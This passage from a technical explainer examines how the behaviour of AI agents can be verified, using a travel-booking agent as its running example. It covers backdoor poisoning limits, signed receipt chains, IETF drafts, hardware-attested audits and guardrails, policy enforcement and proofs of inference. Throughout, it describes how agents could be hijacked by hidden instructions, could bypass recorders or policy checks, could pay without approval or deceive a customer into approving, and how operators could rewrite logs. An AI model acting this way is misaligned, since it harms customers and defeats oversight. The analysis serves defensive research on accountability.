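Later work has narrowed down who could plant such a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If training on $m_a$ labelled examples is enough to install the trigger, a defender with that many labelled examples can learn the trigger by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

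Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. The result does not apply to the known cryptographic backdoors, because their makers control more than the labels. Kaneko cites the 2022 constructions and 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote a trigger directly into a model's weights.

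The developer of the travel agent's model is therefore much better placed to hide an unfindable trigger than an outsider who slips mislabelled examples into the training data. However, Kaneko's defender needs access to the weights and inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The travel company has neither, because it rents its model and has never seen a trigger.

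## Can signed records show what the agent did?

When the customer complains in June about the $1,400 ticket, her signed copy of the specification stops the company from denying its $500 rule. The company can still reply that the agent asked her in February and she said yes. To settle this, they need a record of the booking itself.

Several developers propose using receipts, each a signed record of one action or decision. Software can write a receipt each time an agent uses a tool.

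### A chain of three receipts

Suppose the agent's software wrote these receipts in February:

| Receipt | Content | Hash of the previous receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, found a flight for $1,400 | None |
| 2 | 10:03, price is over the limit, approval needed | Hash of receipt 1 |
| 3 | 10:04, paid $1,400 without approval | Hash of receipt 2 |

Each receipt after the first contains the hash of the one before it, so together they form a hash chain. The software signs every receipt, including the hash inside it. If $r_i$ is receipt $i$ and $p_i$ is the previous hash stored in it, the customer's software verifies the three signatures and then checks that

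$$p_2 = H(r_1), \qquad p_3 = H(r_2)$$

Some changes to the record make this check fail, and others don't:

| Change | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An outsider edits the price in receipt 1 | Fails, because the signature and the hash no longer match |
| Somebody swaps receipts 1 and 2 | Fails, because the hashes are in the wrong order |
| Somebody deletes receipt 2 | Fails, because receipt 3 contains the hash of a missing receipt |
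| Somebody deletes receipt 3 | Passes |
| The agent pays through a tool that writes no receipts | Passes |
| The holder of the signing key writes three new receipts | Passes |

Separate signatures would have been enough to reveal the outsider's edit. The chain's main contribution is to reveal deletions in the middle.

A sequence of signed receipts can't show that its latest receipts are missing, because the earlier ones contain nothing about what came after them. Farley (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the latest one.

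The last row of the table matters most in a dispute with the travel company, because the company holds the signing key. The company can write a new receipt 2 in which the customer approves the price, recompute the hashes and sign everything again in well under a second.

The defence is to put the number of receipts and the final hash somewhere the company can't change them, such as a transparency log or the customer's inbox. If the company had emailed her "3 receipts" and the hash of receipt 3 on the day of the booking, she could now tell if the last receipts were missing or the chain had been rewritten. As Farley notes, a company that keeps this information next to the receipts can delete it along with them. The company could also keep two chains and show them to different readers, as a dishonest log operator can do with two trees.

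An outside anchor fixes the record's contents only from the moment the company publishes it. If the software had already written "customer approved" at 10:03 without anyone asking the customer, the anchor makes that false receipt permanent.

### Actions that nobody recorded

AgentTrace is an open-source tool that records coding agents' sessions. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, by its developer, describes several ways a recorder can miss an action. Recording may start after the session begins. The agent may start a second program that the recorder isn't attached to, or send a network request that bypasses the recorder's proxy. AgentTrace can hash-chain what it captures, but a check of that chain will still succeed in all these cases.

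The post suggests labelling each important fact in a record, for example as "observed", "inferred" or "missing". "Test suite passed" might come from the test program's exit code or from the agent's summary of the tests. Similarly, in the travel agent's record, "Customer approved" is much better evidence if the software logged a button click than if the agent inferred approval from a chat in which she seemed happy with the price.

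### Four drafts from 2026

Developers submitted several proposals for agent records to the IETF in 2026, and four of them illustrate the main choices. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for whole sessions. Farley's receipts record decisions about whether an agent may use a tool. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) combines receipts with a system for delegating authority to agents. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) proposes a chain that the agent signs itself.

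| Draft | Who signs | What the signed record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever records the session, which may be the agent | Messages, tool calls and, where available, the model's reasoning |
| Farley | A gateway between the agent and its tools | The decision to allow, deny, limit or hold a tool call |
| Pidlisnyi | The agent signs its intention, and the gateway signs the decision and the result | One action, in up to three linked receipts |
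| Dembowski | The agent's own key | Completed, failed and denied actions |

These are all individual drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Dembowski's was due to expire on 22 October 2026. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session on auditing agents, but the IETF declined the request in July.

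Farley's format links most directly to a behaviour specification. Each receipt can contain a hash of the exact policy files that the gateway applied, and the operator can publish those files for anyone to check. If a receipt shows that the gateway allowed a $1,400 payment without approval under a policy that forbids it, the company's own signed record is evidence against it.

But "allow" means only that the gateway permitted the payment. The payment may have failed, or the agent may never have sent it. Farley therefore requires a separate receipt for what happened next, and warns that readers often confuse the two.

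Receipts in this format can also list supporting evidence, such as a bank's confirmation of the customer's identity. The company's gateway writes that entry too, and could include the bank's name without any confirmation from the bank. Under Farley's rule, the entry counts as independent only if it carries the bank's own signature and the reader got the bank's public key from somewhere other than the receipt.

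Pidlisnyi's three receipts record an action from start to finish. The agent first signs what it intends to do, including a hash of the exact request. The gateway recomputes that hash from the request it is about to send, so the agent can't get approval for a $400 payment and then make one for $1,400. Each approval can be used only once and expires after a set time. After sending the request, the gateway signs the result as succeeded, failed or unknown.

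The design is careful, but in July 2026 it was still mostly unimplemented. The published software packages did not include the gateway and did not yet produce the common receipt format. Pidlisnyi also discusses a hijacked agent that still has its key and signs false statements about itself. These signatures are valid, and the draft leaves this attack unsolved.

Birkholz and colleagues aim to assure readers that a recorded conversation is the one that actually occurred. But in their security section, they say that a signature shows who produced the record but "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The format also places a summary, with the agent's vendor and the session's start and end times, in a header that the signature doesn't cover, so a reader should take those details from the signed part.

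A hash chain is weaker still without signatures, because anyone who can write to the file can replace the whole chain, even if they have no key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) makes signatures optional.

### Does "Proof-of-Behavior" prove behaviour?

Dembowski's introduction makes three strong claims for the protocol, and the rest of the draft doesn't support them.

The first is that neither the agent nor its operator can change or delete a record without detection. But according to the security section, someone who controls both the signing key and the file of records can rewrite the entire history. The draft recommends storing the agent's key in a file that only its owner can read, and on the travel company's server that owner is the company.

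A "denied" record shows that the agent's key signed the word "denied". Dembowski also claims that it proves the agent was blocked, but the agent could have made the same payment a minute later through a tool that the policy check doesn't cover.

The third claim is that "the absence of such a record proves the policy was not consulted." This doesn't follow even if everyone is honest. When the policy allows an action, the software writes no "denied" record. It prepares an ordinary receipt in memory, carries out the action, and only then signs and saves the receipt. If the program crashes after paying for the ticket but before saving the receipt, there is a payment and no receipt, even though the software consulted the policy. An agent can also skip the check, and Dembowski describes two ways to do so.

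The draft offers three sensible remedies. The operator can run the policy check and the recording outside the agent's process, have a separate service also sign each receipt, and publish hashes in an outside log. An operator who did all three would have a fairly trustworthy log of the actions that passed through the recorder. But the remedies are optional, and "signed action log" would be a more accurate name for what the basic protocol produces.

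### Records from several parties

The value of a record depends largely on who keeps it. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. With only one party's log, she may be unable to tell which of the three agents was at fault.

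Their answer is that the user, the agent and the outside service should each record their own part and label it with a shared identifier. For the $1,400 ticket, the records would have different strengths:

| Who keeps the record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The search, the messages and the stated reasons | The agent can omit or invent entries |
| The gateway | The payment request, the policy and the decision | It covers only requests that pass through it, and the travel company probably runs it |
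| The airline | The payment it received and the ticket it issued | The airline doesn't know whether the agent asked the customer |

The airline has no obvious reason to help the travel company lie about the price, so its record is good evidence that the payment took place. The record doesn't show whether the agent asked the customer before paying. She is the best witness to that, because she would have received the question.

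The company could therefore have her phone sign each approval with a key that the company doesn't hold. If the company later claimed that she had agreed to pay $1,400, she could ask to see the signed approval. A missing approval would now count against the company, which would have had good reason to keep it.

This works less well for the passport rule. If the agent sent her passport number to a dishonest company, that company is unlikely to volunteer its records. Kühlewind and Birkholz list problems they don't solve, including a service that refuses to record, collusion between all the parties, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. A full transcript would show what the agent told her about a hotel, but people could still disagree about whether that advice was honest.

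Somebody also has to compare the records. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) separates the checks a program can do from those that depend on meaning. A program can check that the payment refers to a particular approval and that the hashes match. Whether a business-class ticket fits a request for a "cheap flight" depends on meaning, and Mih would let it affect the program's verdict only after someone had written an explicit rule for it. Even the mechanical checks are hard to get right. In a trial Mih reports, two independently written implementations agreed on only a minority of the shared test cases, partly because of a precondition that neither side had stated.

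### Signed test results

Receipts cover what an agent has already done. A customer who hasn't booked yet may care more about test results, which an auditor or developer can also sign. With an ordinary signed report, she has to trust that the auditor ran the tests and that the developer supplied the same model it sells. The auditor and developer may not trust each other either. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them.

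Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address both problems by running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of a processor described earlier:

1. The TEE starts from published software and produces a remote attestation that includes a new public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model so that only the TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
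3. The TEE runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. It publishes a signed statement in a transparency log. The statement contains hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, together with the score.
5. Later, a TEE serves the model to customers. It stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one, and it can attach a signed statement to each reply that names the model and its score.

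Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The TEE had little memory and no graphics processor (GPU), so they compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. The table compares this compressed model with a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU.

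| Measure | 4-bit model in the TEE | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the audit costs about 48 times as much as it would on a GPU. The introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that compares an ordinary processor, without a TEE, to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with their own protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

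The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the first came from the second. Even if that statement is true, the two models can perform differently. Here their general-knowledge scores differed by more than seven percentage points, though other settings may account for some of the gap. Even the same 4-bit model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on three machines because it chooses its words partly at random, and the hardware signs whichever score a given run produces.

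Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues have since built a system that runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in their protected modes (*PAL\*M*, 2026). Besides test results, it can attest that a certain dataset and training program produced a certain model, that one model is a compressed version of another, or that a chat session took place with a given model. Engineers call this property attestation, because the reader learns that the model has some property without seeing the model or the data.

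Large training datasets don't fit into protected memory, so the program fetches records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter them at any time. *PAL\*M* hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the results using a hash that comes out the same in any order. The final value therefore identifies the data the program actually used.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Their stated aim was a low overhead relative to protected computing in the same environment, so the figure probably excludes the overhead of the protected mode itself. They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving that security protocols work. The proof assumes that there are no physical attacks on the hardware, such as TEE.fail.

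These systems provide good evidence that a particular model got a particular score, but a score for the model alone may not carry over to the whole travel agent. The customer also can't judge a secret test from its hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so she relies on the regulator to have noticed if the test included no expensive flights.

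### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor runs a good test of the complete travel agent on 3,000 bookings over $500, the agent asks for approval every time, and a TEE signs the result. How often might the agent still break the rule?

Zhou's bound for replayed answers works here too. If the agent fails independently with probability $p$ on each booking, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

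$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For a large number of tests $n$ with no failures, the bound is roughly $3/n$. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 unapproved payments in a million such bookings. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 tests aren't enough to show that.

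To reduce the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests. If each test took 200 tokens of output, the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues would take about ten years on one machine and cost about $35,000. The ordinary GPU could run the tests in about five weeks for around $700, but without the hardware's signature.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and made 100 versions of each by changing the city and the date. If the agent treats all versions of a scenario alike, there are only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

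The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose one real booking in 100 involves a hotel page with hidden instructions, and the agent breaks the rule in a fifth of those cases. It then fails in 0.2% of all bookings. If the auditor's bookings include no such pages, the agent can pass all 3,000 tests even though its real failure rate is twice the supposed upper bound.

Receipts from real bookings would avoid this problem. If a gateway had recorded a million payments over $500 and the customer had approved every one, the same formula would give a bound of about three in a million for that period. But the travel company holds the gateway's key. It could remove 1,000 unapproved payments, which would shorten the file by only 0.1%, then rebuild the chain and sign it again.

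## Which rules can be enforced or proved instead of promised?

Even an honest record of the $1,400 payment helps the customer only after the money has gone. The company could instead put a program between the agent and the bank that refuses any unapproved payment over the limit. It would then matter much less whether the language model follows the rule. But the program can enforce a rule only if it can check whether an action breaks it, and the travel agent's three rules differ a lot in how easy they are to check.

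| Rule | What a program needs to know | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before paying more than $500 for a trip | The price, earlier payments for the same trip, and whether the customer approved | Yes, before each payment |
| Give the passport number only to the carrier | Where the number goes, and which companies are carriers | Only where it can see the data move |
| Always give honest advice | What the agent knew, what it left out, and how the customer understood it | Nobody knows an exact test |

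Nobody has defined honest advice precisely enough for a program to test it. That problem comes before the question of whether honesty is decidable, which in computer science means that some program always stops with the correct yes or no. Nobody has proved that honesty is undecidable.

### Two payments under the limit

A hasty programmer might enforce the first rule by allowing a payment $p$ if $p \le 500$ or the customer has approved it. In the earlier example, the outbound and return flights are $300 each, so both payments pass and the agent spends $600 of the customer's money on one trip without asking the customer.

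The signed rule is about trips, so the program has to remember what the agent has already spent. If $S$ is the total so far for this trip, it should allow the next payment only if

$$S + p \le 500 \quad \text{or the customer has approved } S + p$$

This stops the second flight, but someone or something has to decide which payments belong to one trip. If the agent labels its own payments, it can label the return flight as a new trip, by mistake or because text on a web page led it to. It would be safer if the customer's request opened the trip and the program attached an identifier that the agent can't change.

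A subtler bug appears if the agent sends both payments at the same moment. The program may check each one before recording the other, read $S = 0$ twice, and allow both. To prevent this, it has to reserve the money before paying. None of this is difficult for an experienced programmer, but the first version would have passed any test that used single payments.

### Checks outside the model

The behaviour certificates of Neelou and colleagues, which are signed lists of an agent's permissions, are meant for this kind of enforcement. Code around the agent checks the parameters of each tool call and each request for a file or other resource against the certificate. In one of their examples, an attacker hides text in an invoice telling an accounting assistant to replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. The certificate limits the assistant to reading, so it can't schedule the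 payment even if the text fools it.

The travel agent has to be able to pay, so its certificate would need a condition on the amount rather than a ban on payments. Other parts of the same framework, A2AS, don't enforce anything in this way. Its written policies and warnings about outside text go into the prompt and work only if the model follows them. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may misread these or comply only partly, and that a badly configured certificate can give a false sense of security.

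The security company Wallarm, with which the first two A2AS authors are affiliated, sells a version of the certificate called *Behavior Cert*. It is a signed file that lists the tools an agent may call, the data it may touch and the destinations it may reach. The product can draft the file from the agent's recent behaviour for a person to review and sign. If the travel agent has been sending passport numbers to a hotel chain, though, the draft may well list that chain as a permitted destination. By default, the product also seems to report departures from the certificate rather than block them, so an alert may come too late to stop a passport number from being sent. These departures can prompt a proposal for a blocking rule.

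Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, in public preview, is more explicit about where the checks happen. The software that runs the agent, called the host, stops at eight points and asks for a verdict:

- when a session starts and when it ends
- when the user's input arrives
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each call to a tool
- before the final output goes out

At each point, the host supplies a full description of the situation and a file of policies. The verdict can be to allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it, escalate it to someone who can approve it, or transform it, for example by blanking out part of a text. For the $500 rule, the host would request a verdict before each call to the payment tool, and the policy would escalate any payment that takes the trip over the limit. If nobody is available to approve the payment, the host must block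 it. An error while evaluating the policy also leads to a denial.

The checking program stores nothing between calls. The same inputs therefore always give the same verdict, but the host has to supply the running total $S$. If the host sends only the current price, the two $300 payments pass again. The program only returns a verdict, so it can't block payments made through a tool that the agent can reach without going through the host.

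### Following the passport number

For the passport rule, the host can label data by where it came from, and the policy file can state which labels each tool may receive. In simplified form, a tool $s$ may receive data $d$ only if

$$L(d) \subseteq C(s)$$

where $L(d)$ is the set of labels on the data and $C(s)$ is the set that the tool is cleared for. The carrier's booking tool is cleared for "passport", and the hotel search isn't.

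The language model makes this difficult. Once it has read the passport number, anything it writes might contain the number, perhaps spelled out in words or split between two messages. The host could label everything the model writes from then on as "passport", but then the agent couldn't even email a hotel about breakfast. Searching each message for the digits would let that email through, but would miss the number if the model spelled it out.

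A better solution is to keep the number away from the model so that the model can't leak it. The host can replace the number with a placeholder when the customer enters it, and put the real number back only in calls to the carrier's tool. This works only if the company keeps the list of carriers correct and the customer enters the number in the right box.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists what the surrounding toolkit misses. It appears to predate the version that added the *Agent Control Specification*, so some items may be out of date. An agent that is allowed to read a database and post to a chat service can post the customer list there, because the toolkit checks each action separately. The toolkit also doesn't detect hidden instructions that corrupt the agent's reasoning, or made-up content that the agent passes to a permitted tool. If a developer installs the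 toolkit but forgets to load any policies, it allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as governed.

To check whether advice is honest, the newer specification lets a policy use the output of a classifier or another language model. The policy's verdict is then predictable only after that output is known, and the output can be wrong.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

All of these checks run on the company's own machines. The customer can't see whether the company switched them on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of a processor described earlier. A guardrail here is a program that screens what an agent does or writes. Their system works like this:

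1. The developer publishes the source code of a wrapper program that contains the guardrail.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and records its hash, $\mu$.
3. The developer loads its private agent into the wrapper. The hash doesn't cover the agent, so its prompts can stay secret.
4. A customer sends a question $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail and produces an answer $y$.
5. The TEE signs the hash of the wrapper together with a hash of the question and answer:

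$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_{TEE}}\big(\mu,\; H(x, y)\big)$$

6. The customer's software works out the expected $\mu$ from the published code, hashes the question and answer she has, and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents running GPT-5.1 on Amazon's cloud. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which looks up factual claims on the web. They then simulated tampering, and the check detected it in all 10 trials where they had changed a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 where they had changed a byte of the attestation, and all 100 where they had changed the answer. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect exactly these changes, so the results mainly show that the implementation works.

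The system added 34% to response times on average. Signing accounted for only about a tenth of a second of the added time, and the rest came from encryption and from routing network traffic in and out of the TEE. Loki is slow even without the TEE, taking 16.0 seconds for a fact check, compared with 20.4 seconds with it. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run the same agent. The difference is about $130 a month, which a company that handles bookings could easily afford.

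The guardrails themselves were less impressive. Of the unsafe texts, Llama Guard caught 54% (its recall, $R$), and of the texts it flagged, 59% really were unsafe (its precision, $P$). The usual combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

A customer could hold a valid proof that the guardrail ran on an answer, even if the guardrail failed to recognise that the answer was unsafe. Loki scored 0.76 on false claims and 0.67 on true ones.

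Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety, both because of errors and because a dishonest developer can study the published guardrail and adjust its agent until misleading answers get through. In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof along with false advice. The private agent might also be able to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail, so they suggest restricting it to prompts that contain no executable code.

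Their setup has two more weaknesses. Llama Guard ran on an outside service rather than inside the TEE, so the attestation shows only that the wrapper requested a verdict from that service, and the customer has to trust that the service ran the correct model. The design also doesn't seem to stop a developer from asking the same question repeatedly and forwarding only the answer they prefer, with its genuine proof.

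The proof would be more useful with a simpler guardrail. If the wrapper checked payments against the $500 limit, clever wording couldn't change the result, because the check only compares two numbers. The company would have to keep the payment credentials inside the wrapper, because otherwise payments could bypass the check.

### From a rule to a proof

The customer still has to trust the hardware. Gabbay proposes attaching proofs, called certificates of validity, to actions. These proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in the hardware, and it doesn't matter who sent the action or what software produced it.

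The first step is to state the rule in logic. Let $p_1$ be what the agent has already paid for the trip, $p_2$ the payment it now proposes, and $T$ the total. Let $a$ be 1 if the customer has approved the total and 0 if she hasn't. The rule is then

$$T = p_1 + p_2 \;\text{ and }\; (T \le 500 \;\text{ or }\; a = 1)$$

The second step turns the logic into arithmetic. In Gabbay's translation, a true statement becomes 0 and a false one becomes a positive number:

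| Logic | Arithmetic | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| $u = v$ | $(u - v)^2$ | Zero only if the two are equal |
| A and B | Add the two values | With no negative values, the sum is zero only if both are |
| A or B | Multiply the two values | The product is zero if either is |
| A limit, such as $T \le 500$ | 0 if it holds, otherwise 1 | By definition |

Writing $\rho(T)$ for the value of the limit, the whole rule becomes

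$$(T - p_1 - p_2)^2 + \rho(T)\,(a - 1)^2 = 0$$

If the agent tries to book the two $300 flights without approval, $a = 0$. With the true total of $600, the left side is $0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, so the action fails. If the agent falsely enters $500, the limit holds, but the first term is $(500 - 600)^2 = 10{,}000$. Without approval, no value of $T$ makes the left side zero. If the customer has approved, $a = 1$ and $T = 600$ makes it zero.

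The limit still has to be written as a polynomial, an expression built only from addition and multiplication. A common method is to write $500 - T$ as nine binary digits and require $b(b-1) = 0$ for each digit $b$, so that $b$ must be 0 or 1. If $T$ is above 500, the difference is negative and no choice of digits can produce it.

In the third step, a proof system turns the equations into a short proof. Roughly, the prover commits to its values and then answers a check at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at most at $d$ points, so if there are $q$ possible points, a false claim passes the check with probability at most $d/q$. With a degree of 1,000 and $2^{128}$ points, this probability is negligible.

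Many proof systems keep only the remainder after division by a prime number, so a sum of squares can be zero even when neither square is. With the prime 13, for instance, $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$ leaves a remainder of 0. This could let a false rule pass, so the software that translates the rule has to prevent it. Zinc, one of the systems Gabbay suggests, is designed to work with whole numbers.

### Who vouches for the inputs?

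If the agent is free to choose $a$, it can set $a = 1$, and the proof for the $600 trip will be valid even though nobody asked the customer. The certificate shows only that the rule holds for the values the prover put in, which Gabbay calls "the supplied witness data".

So the approval has to come from somewhere the agent doesn't control. The rule could require a signature on the total from the customer's phone instead of a bare 1, and the payment service could take $p_1$ from its own records. But then the payment service would have both prices and the signed approval, and it could add the prices and compare the total with 500 faster than it could check a proof.

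Certificates make more sense when the checker isn't allowed to see the inputs, or when the check takes a long time. For example, if the customer's employer has a confidential travel budget, the agent could prove to the payment service that a booking fits the budget without revealing the figure. The employer would still have to sign a commitment to the budget, because otherwise the agent could invent a budget.

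The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre, announced a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a UK research funder, in November 2026. It wants to develop attestations that tie data to its source, and proofs that combine these attestations without revealing the data. In its example, a supplier's agent claims that the supplier has a low carbon footprint and sound finances, but the buyer's agent can't check the confidential records. A proof could show that the totals follow from the records, but the records could still be wrong if a factory's emissions meter is inaccurate or someone has tampered with it.

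Gabbay's paper presents a design and reports no benchmarks. It leaves open how to write and audit the rules, how to test the translation software, and how much computation the proofs would need. A valid certificate also doesn't show that the rule was good. If the company had left $p_1$ out, every proof for the two $300 flights would be correct.

### Proofs that a model produced an answer

Researchers have made faster progress on proofs of inference, which people easily confuse with certificates of validity. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt, but not that the answer follows any rule. If the travel agent's model received the $500 rule and still returned an instruction to pay $1,400, the proof would confirm that the instruction came from that model and that prompt.

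Proof of which model produced an answer would stop a provider from secretly substituting another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an approach in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each answer came from it. If the proof also covers the prompt, it can show that the prompt contained the signed specification.

Proving takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, not just the answer (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). A method called sumcheck helps with the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. It reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds. This makes checking the proof much less work, but the prover still has to go through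 all the terms.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of the fastest systems and compares it with two others: zkLLM, which dates from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

| System | Model | Tokens covered | Proving time, on one graphics processor | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |
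| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 seconds | Yes |

Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of that is due to newer hardware. A proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, and one of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. These amounts are small next to a $600 booking, but proving takes 41 to 50 times as much work as running the model. FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

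Each system has important gaps. Sable's proofs are large, at 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. About 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. The provider must also run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. That version's most likely next token matches the original model's 86% of the time.

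FlashProve hides the model's weights, but by default each proof covers only one token and doesn't check the random sampling normally used to choose tokens. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, says a reply that the provider has cut short also passes verification as a shorter reply. If so, a provider could cut "I can book this, but it costs $600, so please confirm" to "I can book this", removing the price and the request for confirmation.

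Proving only part of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The prover commits to the boundaries between all 163 parts of the computation, then proves two fixed parts and three chosen at random. If a provider had swapped the whole model, any of these five parts could expose it. If it had falsified just one part other than the two fixed ones, the random choice would find it less than 2% of the time. The run handled a context of at most eight tokens. The proofs took 21 minutes on ordinary processors, which was under 3% of the total time because computing the answer in whole numbers was extremely slow.

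The travel company rents a closed model, so it can't use any of this unless its provider takes part. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is an attempt to produce proofs for commercial services without changing how they run their models, and to cover hidden prompts as well. So far, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters has taken 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Are provable rules enough?

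Gabbay wants people to trust an action because of the evidence attached to it rather than its origin. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the programme that funds CCTI, similarly aims to move from "empirical to theory-driven guarantees". One could go further and argue that provable rules are all we need, because an agent does most of its damage by spending money, sending data or deleting files, and a program can check each of these. If the customer has opened four trips, a correct payment check stops the agent from spending more than $2,000 without her approval, even if the model doesn't follow its instructions or contains a hidden trigger that no test could find. By contrast, the 3,000 clean tests in the earlier example couldn't rule out one failure in every thousand bookings.

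That is a good argument for checking payments, but it doesn't remove the need for the third rule, because the first rule depends on it. Suppose the agent falsely tells the customer that a $1,400 business-class ticket is the only seat left and that she can cancel it for free. She approves, her phone signs the approval, and every check and proof succeeds, because the agent asked her as the rule required.

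The company can prevent some of the most expensive kinds of dishonesty with rules that a program enforces. It can build the approval screen from the airline's data instead of the agent's description, so that she sees the real price and cancellation terms. It can also require the software to show the commission next to every hotel.

But these rules are narrower than "always give honest advice" and most of the guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Gabbay accepts that mathematics and cryptography can't close the gap between a formal rule and what people wanted from it. For example, an agent that displays every commission correctly can still steer the customer away from a cheaper hotel by dwelling on its one bad review.
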